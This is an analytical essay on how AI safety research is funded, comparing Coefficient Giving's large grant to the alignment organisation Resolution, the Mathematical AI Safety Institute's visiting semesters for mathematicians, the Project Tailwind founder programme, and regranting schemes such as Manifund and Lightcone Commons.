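The research organisation Resolution aims to find stronger reasons to expect advanced AI to be safe before anyone builds it. Its founders think AI companies mostly respond to problems as they appear, with methods that work but give little warning of when they will fail. Resolution will pursue several theoretical approaches at once, test them in experiments, and use AI to automate as much of the research as it can. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people by mid-2028, with its most visible presence in Berkeley.

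Geoffrey Irving leads it. The founding team comes from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

The founders' main argument for putting all this in one organisation is that the approaches depend on each other. For example, research on debate might prove that both AI systems will behave honestly once they have settled on their best strategies. That proof is useless if ordinary training never gets them to those strategies, which is a question for learning theory. If superintelligent AI is three years away, separate organisations that share ideas every six months will have only six exchanges before it arrives, whereas colleagues in one building could have six in a week.

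They also expect AI companies to withhold their strongest models from outsiders with weak security. One large organisation can spread the cost of good security across all its teams. Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because it may want to warn the public loudly if it finds that alignment is harder than people think.

The danger is that 80 people under one chief will come to think alike. Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors a lot of freedom over their subjects and hiring, though all will report to Irving. This may preserve some variety, but probably less than funding the directors separately would, because anyone who thinks Irving's whole approach is mistaken is unlikely to apply.

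Coefficient Giving has limited its risk a little. Resolution can count on $108 million of the $160 million, while the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Because these conditions concern growth, they wouldn't stop the money if Resolution hired 80 people but learned nothing useful.

The founders were already working on alignment, so the grant's counterfactual effect is what they achieve together minus what they would have achieved in their old jobs. That difference may still be large, but UK AISI has lost some of the people who ran the Alignment Project. Their departure may be another reason it didn't open a second round in 2026. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers who can found organisations are scarce, and that hiring them may make the shortage worse.

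### A semester for mathematicians

After winning the Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman said in July that he would work on safety at OpenAI. He told the Toronto Star that a machine learning lab was the best place for him to do it, BetaKit reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. In September he instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, according to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

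MAISI aims to develop precise ways to measure and reduce the risks of AI. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build advanced models. The first full research semester starts in January 2027, so there are no results yet. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes an institute run much like a university department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. It will skip peer review when necessary and publish quickly through lecture notes and blogs.

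A semester-long visit to MAISI looks like a good way to make switching fields easier. A professor can keep her job, and she arrives with colleagues who share her training and are learning the same new subject. A call for proposals could pay for her time, but she would have to learn alone or find her own teachers. She may not continue working on safety after she goes home, though. Madsen and Nielsen found that British researchers who had changed topic for a grant tended to drift back afterwards, and a semester is much shorter than most grants. MAISI could check whether the change lasts by counting how many of its visitors are still working on safety a year later.

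MAISI's first $10 million won't last long if the organisation grows as planned. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* gives MAISI's targets as 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. The money comes to about $333,000 each for 30 people or $100,000 each for 100, and it also has to cover premises and staff. Jackson reports that MAISI is looking for more funders.

Coefficient Giving is also backing two different views of the role of mathematicians. Resolution expects AI to take over a growing share of theoretical work, while Astral Codex Ten recommends MAISI to mathematicians because its work can't be automated. Both views could be partly right. Resolution's founders think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems are still worse at such judgments than the best researchers. MAISI's visitors could supply the definitions and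 leave many of the proofs to AI. If AI soon learns to do both, Resolution will probably benefit more.

### A call for founders

Resolution and MAISI already had founders, whereas Project Tailwind is meant for organisations that still need them. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* says that aviation, medicine and finance have accident investigators, regulators and auditors, and that people are only now starting to build the equivalents for AI. As well as inviting proposals, Coefficient Giving is using talent scouts, holding pitch days and paying a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

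The money comes in three sizes, according to Coefficient Giving:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Start with an exceptional team, or expand one with a strong record |

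The first stage gives Tailwind some of the advantages of a research call. Twenty pre-seed grants of $1 million would cost $20 million. After seeing all 20 teams at work, the funder could give $10 million each to four of them if they did well, bringing the total to $60 million. If it spent the same $60 million on three organisations at the start, it would have to rely on its first impressions. Teams that make fast progress can apply for seed funding after three months, without waiting for their first grant to run out.

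Tailwind could still turn founders into the subcontractors Berger warned about, because an ambitious applicant has an obvious reason to choose a project from Coefficient Giving's list. But Coefficient Giving says it will consider better ideas and expects the best founders to have strong opinions of their own. It also advises applicants to talk to people already working on a problem, because a new team inside an existing organisation may be better than a new organisation. Such a team wouldn't need its own accountant or board.

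Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published how many people have applied or who has won. A smaller programme gives a hint about the supply of founders. In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (2026), keesbrinkmans describes organising a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organisations. In the first two days it had five sign-ups, three of them spam. Five days after he hesitated to book his flight, it had 30 participants and was turning good people away. So an organiser who looks hard can quickly find people who want to be founders. But two weeks is a small commitment, and it will take much longer to learn how many of them can run an organisation.

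Coefficient Giving is trying something similar in global health, with a call inviting people to create or expand funds that could each raise $100 million or more from other donors and spend it.

### Finding people first and employing them later

A funder can also use the tools in sequence, first a prize or small grant to identify capable people and then an organisation to employ them. The Alignment Research Center did this on a small scale when it ran the ELK contest and later hired Jacob Hilton.

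Timaeus, a larger case, received money in 2023 through Manifund's regranting programme, which gives individuals a budget and lets them choose whom to support. Three years later its leaders helped to found Resolution. *Regranting in 2026* argues that, measured by the money that followed, the Timaeus grant alone would more than repay the programme's $5.2 million budget to date, and might be the best AI safety grant of 2023. That measure mostly shows that a small funder and a large one liked the same people, though the early grant may well have been important. Resolution is too new to show whether the funders were right, and Timaeus might have found other money in 2023.

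The same programme also made small grants. In October 2023 Joel Becker used it to give $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long mainly needed a desk and access to models to start experiments he had already planned. A large funder would have trouble justifying the staff time for a grant that size, and the work did not need a new organisation.

Oliver Habryka, who launched the funding platform Lightcone Commons, thinks many of the most effective grants are small. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) quotes him and describes the platform. Applicants answer only four questions, and several donors can share the same evaluators. The first round was expected to distribute about $20 million. Habryka has a financial interest in the argument, because the platform takes 3% of the money it moves and evaluators take another 2%. But his view fits the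 history of MATS, and it suggests a sensible division of labour. Funders with many evaluators can try out many people cheaply, and a funder like Coefficient Giving, which is short of staff time, can expand the few groups that do well.

Organisations can also go back to making small grants. Resolution will give some of its own grant to outside researchers, and it could use that money to test people before hiring them.

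The sequence is weakest between the first grant and the first job. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it worries that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. A doctoral student who enters alignment through an Alignment Project grant could finish it with no second round to apply to and too little experience to join Resolution, which some of the people behind the first round went on to build.
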